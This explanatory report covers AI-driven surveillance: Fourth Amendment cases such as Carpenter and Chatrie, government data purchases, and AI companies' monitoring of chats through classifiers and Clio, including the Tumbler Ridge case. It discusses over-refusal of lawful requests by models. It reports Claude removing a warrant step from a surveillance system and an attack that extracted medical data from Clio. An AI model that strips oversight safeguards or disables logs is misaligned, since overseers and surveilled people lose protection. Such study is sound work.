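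Replacement also takes time. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude and, according to CNBC as relayed by Freedom Bunker, used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. A delay that long can matter if it lets the public or a court find out what is happening. This dispute attracted attention that earlier contracts had not, and it seems unlikely that OpenAI would have published parts of its contract without it. Barak hopes the industry will use the dispute to start testing for help with mass surveillance, as it already does for help with biological weapons.

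Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single developer can plant a secret loyalty in all of them. But a government with several providers can also drop any one that refuses a request. Having more suppliers therefore helps protect the public from a disloyal company, but it helps against an abusive government only when several of them refuse the same thing.

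### Refusals that block lawful work

A model that refuses surveillance requests will sometimes refuse legitimate ones. Police with a warrant need to read a suspect's messages, and prison staff need help with the letters they have no time to open. A request seldom shows whether a judge has approved it, and if an officer claims to have a warrant, the model usually can't check.

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them abusive, and the model refuses 60 percent of the abusive requests and 5 percent of the lawful ones. It will block 12 abusive requests and 49 lawful ones, and let eight abusive ones through. These numbers are invented, but unjustified refusals are likely to outnumber justified ones wherever most requests are lawful. Staff who get about four unjustified refusals for every justified one will soon want a different model.

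Contract terms avoid some of this trouble. Anthropic's limit covered mass surveillance of Americans, so it would not have stopped the department from using Claude to analyse one suspect's calls under a warrant. Contract terms can depend on the scale and purpose of a whole programme, whereas a model often has only the current request to go on. But somebody has to find out when the customer breaks the contract.

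The model could also pass doubtful requests to a person outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general, instead of refusing them. In the invented example, that person would receive 61 of every 1,000 requests. An agency that made 100,000 requests a day would need 6,100 reviews a day, which would take about 127 full-time reviewers at ten minutes per review.

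## Can law replace the limits that cost used to set?

Legal limits matter more as practical ones weaken, because a government can replace a vendor that refuses to help with surveillance but still has to obey the law. But nobody chose the old practical limits, and they protected people unevenly, so it is not obvious that lawmakers should try to restore them.

### Whether the old limits deserve replacing

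In *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), the law professor Harry Surden argues that lawmakers can replace lost practical limits with legal ones. As Bankston and Soltani summarise his theory, physical and technological barriers make some conduct so expensive that people have something close to a right against it, although no law grants one. If new technology suddenly removes that protection, lawmakers can make the conduct difficult again. A warrant requirement does this because an officer has to spend time on the application and give a judge reasons.

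In *The Right to Quantitative Privacy* (2013), David Gray and Danielle Citron argue that people can reasonably expect the government not to gather a great deal of information about them, even if each item is open to view. They say courts should therefore ask whether a technology is capable of broad, indiscriminate surveillance. If it is, the police should not have unrestricted use of it, even when they have used it on only one suspect for one day.

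Ric Simmons, also a law professor, argues that a gain for the police need not be a loss for privacy. In *Ending the Zero-Sum Game* (2013), he treats policing as an industry that uses up money and privacy to produce crime control. Technology that catches more offenders for the same loss of privacy makes the industry more productive, and he thinks courts should encourage it. On this view, cheaper surveillance is welcome unless it also becomes more intrusive.

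Weak enforcement also harms people. In *Underenforcement* (2006), Alexandra Natapoff argues that the state can fail people by leaving the law unenforced, especially in poor neighbourhoods. The child abuse tips that detectives have no time to pursue are an example.

Simmons's argument is strongest when the police already have a good reason to search, for example when they have a warrant for one suspect's messages. Lawmakers have little reason to make such searches expensive again. The argument is weaker when an agency searches 10 million people to find 100, because nearly all the loss of privacy falls on people who have done nothing wrong. High costs used to limit how many people were under surveillance and made officials justify choosing one person over another, and both effects seem worth preserving.

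### Equilibrium adjustment

Orin Kerr argued in 2011 that courts keep, and should keep, a rough balance between the police and suspects. Under his theory of equilibrium adjustment, courts tighten the rules when technology expands police power and loosen them when it helps criminals. In 1925 the Supreme Court let police search cars without a warrant, partly because a car could be gone before an officer obtained one. In 2001 it tightened the rules by requiring police to get a warrant before using a thermal imager to measure the heat coming from a house.

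Language models are a harder case because they let an agency read far more messages, while encryption has shut the police out of many messages altogether. A judge could see the models as giving the police a new advantage or as making up for one they lost. Paul Ohm, who largely accepts the theory, has questioned how well it handles cases in which both sides gain.

Kerr's theory also does not specify how far judges should tighten the rules. Ohm has suggested that solving a crime should take as long on average today as it did in the past, a measure he admits is unorthodox. Courts could check this against police records, but a faster murder investigation would count as a problem to correct. The measure would also miss surveillance that solves no crimes, even if an agency read everybody's email for years.

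### The mosaic theory

The mosaic theory holds that many observations, each lawful by itself, can add up to a search. For example, a month of someone's trips can reveal an illness, a religion or an affair that a single trip to a doctor would not. An appeals court relied on this theory in 2010 when it threw out Antoine Jones's conviction.

Kerr criticised the theory in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012) because nobody had explained how to apply it. An officer following a suspect would have to know on which day lawful watching becomes a search. Courts would also have to decide which observations to consider together, such as whether to combine the city police's photographs with the FBI's phone records.

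The theory seems well suited to language models, which are good at putting fragments together. A person's 200 posts form 19,900 pairs, since *n* items form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Few analysts would compare more than a handful, but software can consider all the posts at once. Lermen and colleagues' system identified people from details that would have revealed little separately.

Judges applying the mosaic theory have mostly looked at how long the police watched someone. That measure doesn't work for automated analysis, because an agency can buy ten years of someone's posts in a morning and have a model summarise them within minutes. To cover this, a court would have to extend the theory considerably and hold that the search begins when the agency analyses the posts, even if it obtained every one of them lawfully.

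### A tenfold fall in cost

Bankston and Soltani wanted a test that was easier to apply. They propose that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if

cost of the old technique / cost of the new technique ≥ 10

Bankston and Soltani admit that their threshold for when cheaper tracking violates the Fourth Amendment, a tenfold drop in cost, is somewhat arbitrary, but it fits the cases they wanted to explain. Over 28 days, following a car with a covert team costs 2.6 times as much as using a radio beeper, which the Supreme Court had allowed on public roads. A beeper costs nearly 300 times as much as a GPS tracker. When the Court decided *Jones*, the FBI had about 3,000 trackers in use. Following that many people with five agents each would have taken 15,000 agents, all on duty around the clock, but the bureau had only 13,785.

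The Supreme Court warned in a 1983 case about a tracking beeper against equating "police efficiency with unconstitutionality". Bankston and Soltani reply that efficiency is desirable, but a radical increase in police power needs new legal limits to prevent abuse.

Their rule compares each technique with the previous generation of technology, so two successive inventions that each made surveillance five times cheaper would cut the cost by a factor of 25 without breaking the rule. A gradual fall in the price of tokens might not break it either.

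The rule has a more basic problem with language models, because Bankston and Soltani's figures leave out the cost of analysis and their essay excludes data mining. Suppose an agency buys a file of one person's posts and movements for $50. An analyst paid $50 an hour would take 20 hours to go through it, while a model would do it for $1. In either case, an officer paid $50 an hour then checks the conclusions. At these invented prices, the result depends heavily on what a court counts. The model is 1,000 times cheaper if the court counts only the analysis, about 20 times cheaper if it also counts the file, and less than that if it adds the officer's time.

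| Costs the court counts | Old technique | Language model | Ratio | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection only | $50 | $50 | 1 | No |
| Analysis only | $1,000 | $1 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Collection, analysis and one hour of checking | $1,100 | $101 | 10.9 | Yes |
| Collection, analysis and two hours of checking | $1,150 | $151 | 7.6 | No |
| Analysis only, if the old technique is a keyword filter | $0.01 | $1 | 0.01 | No |

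The last row is the most awkward, because the language model costs more than the software it replaces and reveals far more. A judge could reasonably say that the keyword filter is the wrong comparison, because only a human reader could have done the same work. That seems right, but the judge would then be comparing what the two techniques reveal, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

### *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*

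The U.S. Supreme Court has protected phone location records without adopting a cost formula. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held, five to four, that the police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a robbery suspect's phone-mast records. The majority relied partly on Justice Alito's remark in *Jones* that long surveillance had been difficult and costly. It reasoned that people had been able to assume the police could not record all their movements, and that a new technology should not take that privacy away. The Court left open whether obtaining fewer than seven days of records would also be a search.

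In *Chatrie*, decided on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applies to even two hours of location records. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. Kagan noted that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. She also rejected the government's argument that the Fourth Amendment should apply only after some number of hours. She asked whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could request records from 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30.

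This removes the mosaic theory's hardest problem, at least for phone location, because nobody has to count hours of tracking. Kagan's reasoning is closer to Gray and Citron's. The officers took only two hours of records, but they could choose those hours from a database of all of a user's movements, which Kagan called a "virtual panopticon".

Alito dissented, although his opinion in *Jones* had supplied much of the reasoning about cost. He would have kept the distinction between brief and prolonged tracking. He also asked why the police need a warrant for location records but not for bank records, and what the ruling means for records of Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. Those records can reveal as much about a person as location records can, and they are well suited to automated analysis.

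The majority did not fully answer him. It compared location records to emails, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sees wide implications in this for other kinds of app data. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision "narrow and incremental". That reading fits what the Court decided, though much of the Court's reasoning supports EFF's broader one.

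The Court also did not decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid. Justice Jackson thought it was invalid because it let officers choose whose movements and names to obtain without returning to a judge. The officers first asked for further data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted, so a company did some of the limiting that a warrant is supposed to do.

### Buying data without a warrant

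Agencies can avoid these rulings by buying the data. According to Just Security, the government maintains that *Carpenter* applies when it compels a company to hand over records, but not when it buys them from a willing seller. *Surveillance for Sale*, in Criminal Legal News, notes that courts have not squarely decided whether this is right, and that an agency buying data needs money in its budget rather than probable cause.

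That leaves cost as the main limit, and apparently a weak one. Just Security cites reports that U.S. Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day.

The government's position has some logic, since advertisers and foreign governments can buy much of the same data and a purchase forces nobody to disclose anything. But the person in the records usually has no say in the sale. The Court held in *Chatrie* that people do not give up their privacy merely by using ordinary phone services, so a broker arguably should not be able to give it up for them. Gorsuch's approach might also help, since it treats location records as the user's property, which a broker should not be able to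 sell. The government would presumably answer that users agreed to the sale by accepting an app's terms.

Congress could stop federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would do this. The House passed it in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a similar bill supported by members of both parties, was still pending in July 2026. CyberScoop quotes Don Bell of The Constitution Project as saying that *Chatrie* shows the need for such a law. Even with a ban on purchases, agencies could still run language models on data they had lawfully obtained in other ways.

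Until then, agencies mostly follow rules written by the executive branch. A 2024 framework calls for extra protection for sensitive purchased data, but each agency decides what is sensitive, for example by judging whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information. On June 5, 2026, President Trump replaced the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI with his own. Just Security reports that the new memorandum requires AI use to be consistent with civil liberties and privacy law but does not explain how agencies should ensure this. The memorandum left the details to a policy framework due that September.

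### Collecting Americans' messages abroad

Foreign intelligence law permits much surveillance without individual warrants. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA target foreigners overseas, and the NSA also collects the messages of Americans who communicate with them. A secret court approves the programme's procedures but not the individual targets. There were almost 350,000 targets in 2025, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 after disagreements in Congress, but a month later the programme was still running under the court's earlier approvals.

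Executive Order 12333 permits even broader collection abroad, with no court supervising it. Under one programme, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. People could hardly have listened to all those calls, but software could transcribe and summarise them before the recordings expired.

Both authorities rely on minimisation rules, which limit how long agencies keep Americans' messages, when analysts may search for an American and whether a report may name one. Just Security argues that language models weaken all these rules, mainly because the rules assume a person will do the searching and reading.

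### Europe's limits on live facial recognition

The European Union has tried a different method for live biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Its AI Act of 2024 prohibits the police from using it in public places except to search for particular victims or missing people, prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate a suspect in certain serious crimes. Each country must first pass its own law allowing such use, and a court or independent authority must approve each operation in advance. In an emergency, the police can begin without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If they do not get it, they must stop and delete the data.

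These rules depend on purpose, so they do not loosen when cameras or software become cheaper, as a rule that relies on cost would. They also allow the police to look only for specific people, so a force cannot scan a crowd merely to see who is there.

The EU's AI Act is much less strict about searching recorded footage than live footage, even though a recording can reveal as much. It exempts systems used exclusively for national security. It also bans software that infers someone's political opinions from biometric data, such as a face, but not a language model that infers them from messages. Other European laws restrict this kind of analysis, but the AI Act's most specific protections concern people's faces and bodies rather than what they write.

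### Limits built into the work

Lawmakers can also deliberately make surveillance slower or smaller. The FBI's searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans fell from nearly 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the following year and 5,518 in 2024, according to official transparency reports. During this period the FBI stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default and required a lawyer to approve large batches. These extra steps probably prevented many searches that nobody had a strong reason to make. The true fall may be smaller than the figures suggest, because the Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2025 that agents had used a filtering tool whose searches the FBI had not been counting.

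A cap on searches works only if each search covers a limited number of people. Under the Section 702 rules, an analyst searching for an American has to enter an identifier such as a name or email address. A language model can answer a question such as who is organising a protest, and Just Security points out that it may produce an American's name without anyone having typed it. One question can cover 10 million people, so a cap of 100 questions a day would restrict very little. A cap on the number of people whose messages the model reads, or whose names it reveals, would be more effective.

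Logging should still work fairly well under automation, and may even improve, because software can record every query and every document it opens, which people seldom do. But a log of searches does not necessarily show what a model inferred. If a report hides an American's name and the model works out who it is, there may be no formal request to reveal it for an auditor to find. The logs will also be very large if AI agents run hundreds of searches for each request. Auditors could use language models to read them, which is one of the more promising uses of automated analysis, provided that the audited agency does not control the auditors' software. The consultant in Mali had Claude remove the warrant step from a surveillance system, and someone with similar access could presumably switch off a log.

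Deletion is probably the strongest of these limits, because no future model can read data that no longer exists. Google's transfer of location records to users' phones had a similar effect. But agencies often write exceptions into their deletion rules. They are generally supposed to delete unreviewed messages about Americans after five years, unless a senior official decides in writing that the messages serve an authorised intelligence purpose, and a model can write thousands of such justifications. Deletion also has to include summaries, embeddings and any model trained on the messages, or much of the information will remain.

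Officials who sign off on justifications can be overwhelmed as easily as people who check flags. Five officials facing 10,000 justifications a day would have 14 seconds for each. A 2025 study in the *Harvard Law Review* of more than 33,000 warrant applications in Utah found that judges took a median of three minutes to review an application and approved over 93 percent on first submission. Some of these applications were no doubt simple, and officers may rarely submit weak ones. But the time it takes to write an application has also kept the number down, and language models will make writing one much faster. Limiting how many cases one official may approve in a day would make sign-off more meaningful, but it would delay some urgent cases.

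Budget cuts are the most direct way to restore a practical constraint, but they are badly suited to limiting automated analysis. If the price of analysis falls tenfold and the legislature halves the budget, the agency can still analyse five times as much as before. It may also cut something other than the software. An agency that spends $1 million on software and $9 million on staff could absorb a 20 percent cut by dismissing people who check the software's output, which would leave more mistakes uncorrected.

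A legislature can target a particular programme by refusing to fund it. In 2003 Congress ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search many kinds of personal records for signs of terrorism. Reporters later found that parts of the research had continued at the NSA. Congress would have had to forbid the activity itself to keep other agencies from taking it up.

### Does a machine's reading invade privacy?

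Judge Posner argued in The Washington Post in 2005 that automatic sifting of intercepted messages does not invade privacy, since "a computer is not a sentient being". He held that sifting protects people, because it keeps most of their messages away from intelligence officers. In his view, the invasion begins when a person looks at what the computer has selected.

Automated scanning can be less intrusive than human reading. Most people would rather have a spam filter scan their email than have a neighbour read it. A prison that used software to pick out threatening letters could leave most inmates' family letters unread, which would be better than having staff read everything.

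Bruce Schneier answered this kind of argument in a 2014 essay, *Surveillance by Algorithm*. He observed that people don't mind if a dog sees them undressed, because the dog can't understand, remember or tell anyone, but that a computer is different if it stores what it finds and passes some of it on to people. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that the law should sometimes attribute what a program knows to the organisation that runs it. Otherwise a company or an agency could use information about someone and still deny knowing it.

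Posner was writing about software that looked for names, addresses and phone numbers. A language model can record that someone is depressed, has lost faith in the government or is having an affair. If such a conclusion goes into a database or triggers an automatic penalty, it can harm the person before any official reads it. People may also write less freely if they know that a model reads every message, even if they trust that no human will. Legal protection that begins only when a person first looks now seems to come too late.

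*Chatrie* only partly settles when a search begins. To find the 19 phones near the credit union, Google's computers had to scan the location records of a vast number of other users. Gorsuch wrote that the government conducted a search when it compelled Google to go through Chatrie's data, before the officers examined the results. The majority described the police gaining access to Chatrie's records, and did not say whether the people whose records the computers scanned and ruled out had also been searched.

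American law makes an exception for some tests that reveal only whether something illegal is present. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a trained dog's sniff of a car during a lawful traffic stop is not a search, because it reveals only the presence of drugs that nobody has a right to possess. Software that detected only known images of child abuse might qualify for similar treatment. The exception would be harder to apply to a model looking for people who are planning an attack, because the model has to interpret lawful speech and will sometimes be wrong. In the earlier hypothetical search of 10 million people, a system that revealed only its matches would still show officers the messages of 99,999 innocent people.

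Computer scientists have designed systems that reveal only matching records. Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum proposed one in 2014 after studying the case of two bank robbers known as the High Country Bandits. The FBI had obtained lists of the phones near several of the banks, with more than 150,000 numbers in total, and looked for phones that appeared on more than one list. In the proposed system, the lists stay encrypted, and several independent authorities must cooperate to show the police only the numbers that the lists have in common.

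How many innocent people such a system reveals depends on how many lists it compares. If *N* phones are in the region and each has a chance *q* of being near any one of *k* crime scenes, the expected number of phones that appear on all the lists by coincidence is

*N* × *q*^*k*

If each of a million phones had a 2 percent chance of appearing on any given list, two lists would share about 400 phones by coincidence, three would share about eight, and four would probably share none. The real numbers would be higher because some people live near one another or commute along the same road.

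This works because the criterion is exact and hard to broaden. In 2021, Apple announced a system that would compare photos on people's phones with a list of known child abuse images and reveal nothing to the company until an account had about 30 matches. Security researchers objected that a government could demand that Apple add other images, such as political posters, and that users would have no way to tell. Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

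An agency can change what a language model looks for by writing one new sentence in its instructions. A court could approve the exact wording and require the agency to prove that it used no other instructions, and auditors could test how often the system flags innocent people. These rules would be stricter than most procedures agencies follow today. But the agency would still be running everybody's messages through the model, and the public would be relying on the court to keep the search narrow.

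## What limits how closely AI companies watch their users?

The main limits on how closely AI companies watch their users are the companies' own promises, objections from business customers, and having too few people to investigate what monitoring software flags. Companies already use such software to check customers' conversations for misuse. They don't need a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and users agree to this review when they accept a company's terms of service.

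### What the terms allow

How long a company may keep a conversation depends on who had it and whether the software flagged it.

| Provider and type of conversation | Kept for |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumers who allow training on their chats | Up to 5 years |
| Anthropic, consumers who do not | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, flagged consumer chats | Up to 2 years, and their safety scores up to 7 |
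| Anthropic, deleted chats in business products | Up to 30 days, or 2 years if flagged |
| Anthropic, approved "zero data retention" customers | Not stored, except to comply with law or combat misuse, but classifier results are kept |
| OpenAI, developers and businesses using its API (2025 policy) | Up to 30 days, or not stored for approved customers |

Anthropic may keep the safety score of a flagged chat five years longer than the chat itself, and once the chat is deleted, nobody can check whether the score was fair.

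Courts can override these retention periods. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The order applied to new conversations until late September. It did not affect zero-retention customers, whose conversations OpenAI had never stored.

Staff read far less than the terms allow. In *Clio*, a paper on one of Anthropic's monitoring tools, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) write that a small number of employees can open conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing the usage policy. They add that users send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read.

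Business customers have had more success than consumers in limiting review. But on June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping everything customers sent to its most capable models, along with the models' answers, for 30 days. The rule covered zero-retention customers, including those who used the models through another company's service. On Amazon's Bedrock service, for instance, AWS requires customers to switch on data sharing with the model's provider before they can use certain models. Anthropic promised to log human access to the data and not to train on it, according to a passage quoted in a forum thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*.

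Businesses complained that Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule made it hard to use Mythos and Fable 5.1 with sensitive information, as Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic relaxed the rule within three months but did not drop it entirely. *API and data retention* still lists 30 days as the rule for these models unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic will continue automated monitoring but let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Until that is ready, eligible organisations can have zero retention for their own internal applications. Someone who asks Claude about an illness lacks that bargaining power, although they can refuse to let the chat be used for training and can delete it.

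### From a classifier to an investigator

Companies usually monitor conversations in stages. A classifier that uses little compute checks all the traffic, and a more capable model rereads what the classifier flags. A person then looks at the remaining cases and decides whether to close the account or tell the police.

Safety classifiers miss some harmful conversations and flag some harmless ones. In late 2024 Tamkin and colleagues had a language model score how concerning each of 500,000 Claude conversations was, then compared the scores with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged similar conversations. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, probably because the personal details in a CV made the request look like an attempt to track someone. They also wrongly flagged programmers asking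 about network security and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a sword does.

The same classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked for a translation of it. They flagged only 31 percent of conversations in a group involving unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These figures are approximate because the researchers treated the language model's scores as correct after checking them against human judgement on just 200 conversations. Anthropic has presumably improved its classifiers since.

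Sometimes the classifiers are not running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not covered 133 million conversations with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The second stage exists mainly to save money. In January 2026 Anthropic researchers described *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a system in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. It needed about a fortieth of the computing power of their earlier design and refused 0.05 percent of real traffic. They built it to block dangerous answers, but the same arrangement also works for finding dangerous people. Some filters stop far more. Anthropic says its safeguards for Claude Fable 5 redirect questions about hacking, biology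 and chemistry to a weaker model in under 5 percent of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. If the true share is anywhere near 5 percent, people could not review all of those sessions.

In a hypothetical example, a company handles 100 million conversations a day, each 1,000 tokens long. A cheap model reads them all at $0.10 per million tokens and flags 0.05 percent. A stronger model rereads the flagged conversations and clears nine in ten. Each rereading, with a 300-token verdict, costs 2.5 cents at the prices Forrester gives for Fable 5 ($10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written). Human reviewers paid $50 an hour then spend three minutes on each remaining conversation.

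| Stage | Conversations a day | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 100,000,000 | $3.7 million |
| Stronger model | 50,000 | $0.5 million |
| Human reviewers | 5,000 | $4.6 million |

The company needs about 54 reviewers. They cost slightly more than both models together, even though they see only one conversation in 20,000. Without the stronger model, the company would need about 540 reviewers. Three minutes is only enough time to read a conversation of that length, and a difficult case can take a group of people much longer.

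AI companies publish few figures on human review. OpenAI said in August 2025 that a small team reviews the chats of users who seem to be planning to harm others and can ban their accounts. If the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm, it may tell the police. Anthropic says it shares information about misuse with authorities and other companies "where appropriate". Its investigators found the state surveillance operations in Mali, Iran and China, but the company does not give an error rate for their decisions.

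### Studying conversations without reading them

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, shows staff what people use Claude for without anyone reading their chats. A cheap model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. The software then groups similar summaries by applying k-means clustering to their embeddings.

Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts. A stronger model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information. Staff then see groups such as "Explain and analyze economic theories and their real-world applications", with the number of conversations in each.

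Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, or about 0.05 cents each. Writing the summaries accounts for $45 of this. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need about three minutes for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. Reading 100,000 of them would take 5,000 hours and cost $250,000 at $50 an hour, about 5,000 times as much as Clio.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94 percent to the correct topic out of 20. On a similar set about harmful subjects, the figure was 84 percent. The researchers think part of the drop came from Claude's reluctance to write convincing examples.

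A language model tested privacy by rating material from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), with 3 or above counting as acceptable. About 10 percent of 5,000 real conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. The model had rated 98 percent of 1,237 test examples correctly, so it might have missed an occasional leak.

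Outsiders have since tested Clio too. In 2026 researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each used it to study about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Before Anthropic published the results, it gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from them. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the team could not identify anyone, although it linked one group to a popular open-source project. For *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65 percent of the artificial chats they targeted. They dispute that the audit rules out such leaks. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult to be worthwhile.

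When Anthropic uses Clio to catch misuse, it removes some of these protections, including the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic tells users that Clio gives its employees no access to raw conversations, but this evidently refers to Clio's use in research on general patterns.

The safety version can find misuse that no single conversation would reveal. It found a large group of chats in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and banned them.

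Clio's descriptions can also make users look worse than they are. Anthropic warned its outside researchers that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions encourage the model to name harmful behaviour. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will find something wrong, however trivial, in every one. Anthropic does not ban accounts based on Clio's groups alone.

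Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Companies have to use classifiers and human reviewers to catch a lone user who may be planning violence.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed their mother and half-brother at home and then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026).

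The account had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's automated system flagged the posts and passed them to staff. Anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that about a dozen employees then debated whether to call the police, as Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* reports. Management decided not to call them and closed the account instead.

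OpenAI's rule at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before the company reported a user to police, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company said it avoided reporting people too readily because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns. The classifier had caught the account and people had looked at it, so better detection would not have changed the outcome in June 2025, but a lower threshold for calling the police might have.

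Calling the police might not have prevented the attack either. Officers had already been to the family's home several times over mental health concerns. A report of violent posts could have persuaded them to do more, or they could have treated it as one more worrying sign about someone they already knew.

The ban achieved little. In a letter to the Canadian government on February 26, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the shooter had used a second account. The company found it only after the shooter's name became public, although it had software meant to catch banned users who return. Joveski (2026) describes a November media report alleging that ChatGPT had engaged in violent fantasies with the shooter and given advice on weapons in the months before the attack. If those chats took place on the second account, OpenAI had lost track of a user it already considered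 worrying enough to ban.

In her letter, O'Leary also described a looser rule for reporting users to the police. OpenAI no longer expects a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it reports them, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. Under this rule, she wrote, the company would report the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and regular checks on how sensitive its automated systems should be.

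According to the letter, OpenAI had begun revising its criteria months earlier, but it did not tell Global News exactly when. The date matters because, if the new rule was in force before February, OpenAI could have applied it to accounts it had already banned. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later said the company would review its old flags, but OpenAI did not confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). A language model could reread old flagged chats cheaply, so the limit would again be the number of people available to judge the borderline ones.

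### The dispute over telling the police

OpenAI now has strong reasons to report more to the police. Canada's justice minister threatened new legislation if the company did not change quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised to Tumbler Ridge in April, according to Fortune (2026). In September British Columbia sued the company in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). People had already filed more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms before that month's cases, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

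A company risks much less by reporting a harmless person than by failing to report a dangerous one. The harmless person may never learn why the police came, and would find it hard to sue. Fear of blame therefore pushes the company to report too much, just as it can push an intelligence analyst to pass on a weak warning.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. The company had said in August that it did not refer such cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If it reported one in a hundred, police around the world would receive 12,000 reports a week, nearly all about people who needed help rather than police intervention.

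Therapists have faced a similar problem for decades. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The therapist in that case had told the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go. The patient later killed the woman he had talked about. A therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, but an AI company's reviewer has only a transcript, which may be a threat, a short story or a test of what the chatbot will say.

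Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that companies should be more open about their rules instead of reporting more people. He wrote it in the month of the attack, while ministers were pressing OpenAI to change. Publishing the rules would let users know what might get them reported to the police, and would let outsiders compare companies' thresholds for reporting. It would not settle where the threshold should be, and a very precise rule might show people how to stay just below it.

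A legal duty to monitor users could backfire in the United States. If the government ordered companies to search every chat for threats, courts might treat the companies as its agents and apply the Fourth Amendment to the searches. American law does not require companies to search even for child abuse material, though they must report any they find. A duty to report only what a company finds avoids the Fourth Amendment problem, but gives the company a reason to look less closely.

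Wider automated review can catch coordinated misuse that no human reader would notice and, like a spam filter, it lets most people's messages go unread by humans. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts, and a system that scores all of this creates new records. Even if the company made them to prevent violence, a court could order it to hand them over for an unrelated case. People who expect to be reported to the police may also stop confiding in a chatbot, including some whom it might have persuaded to get help. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

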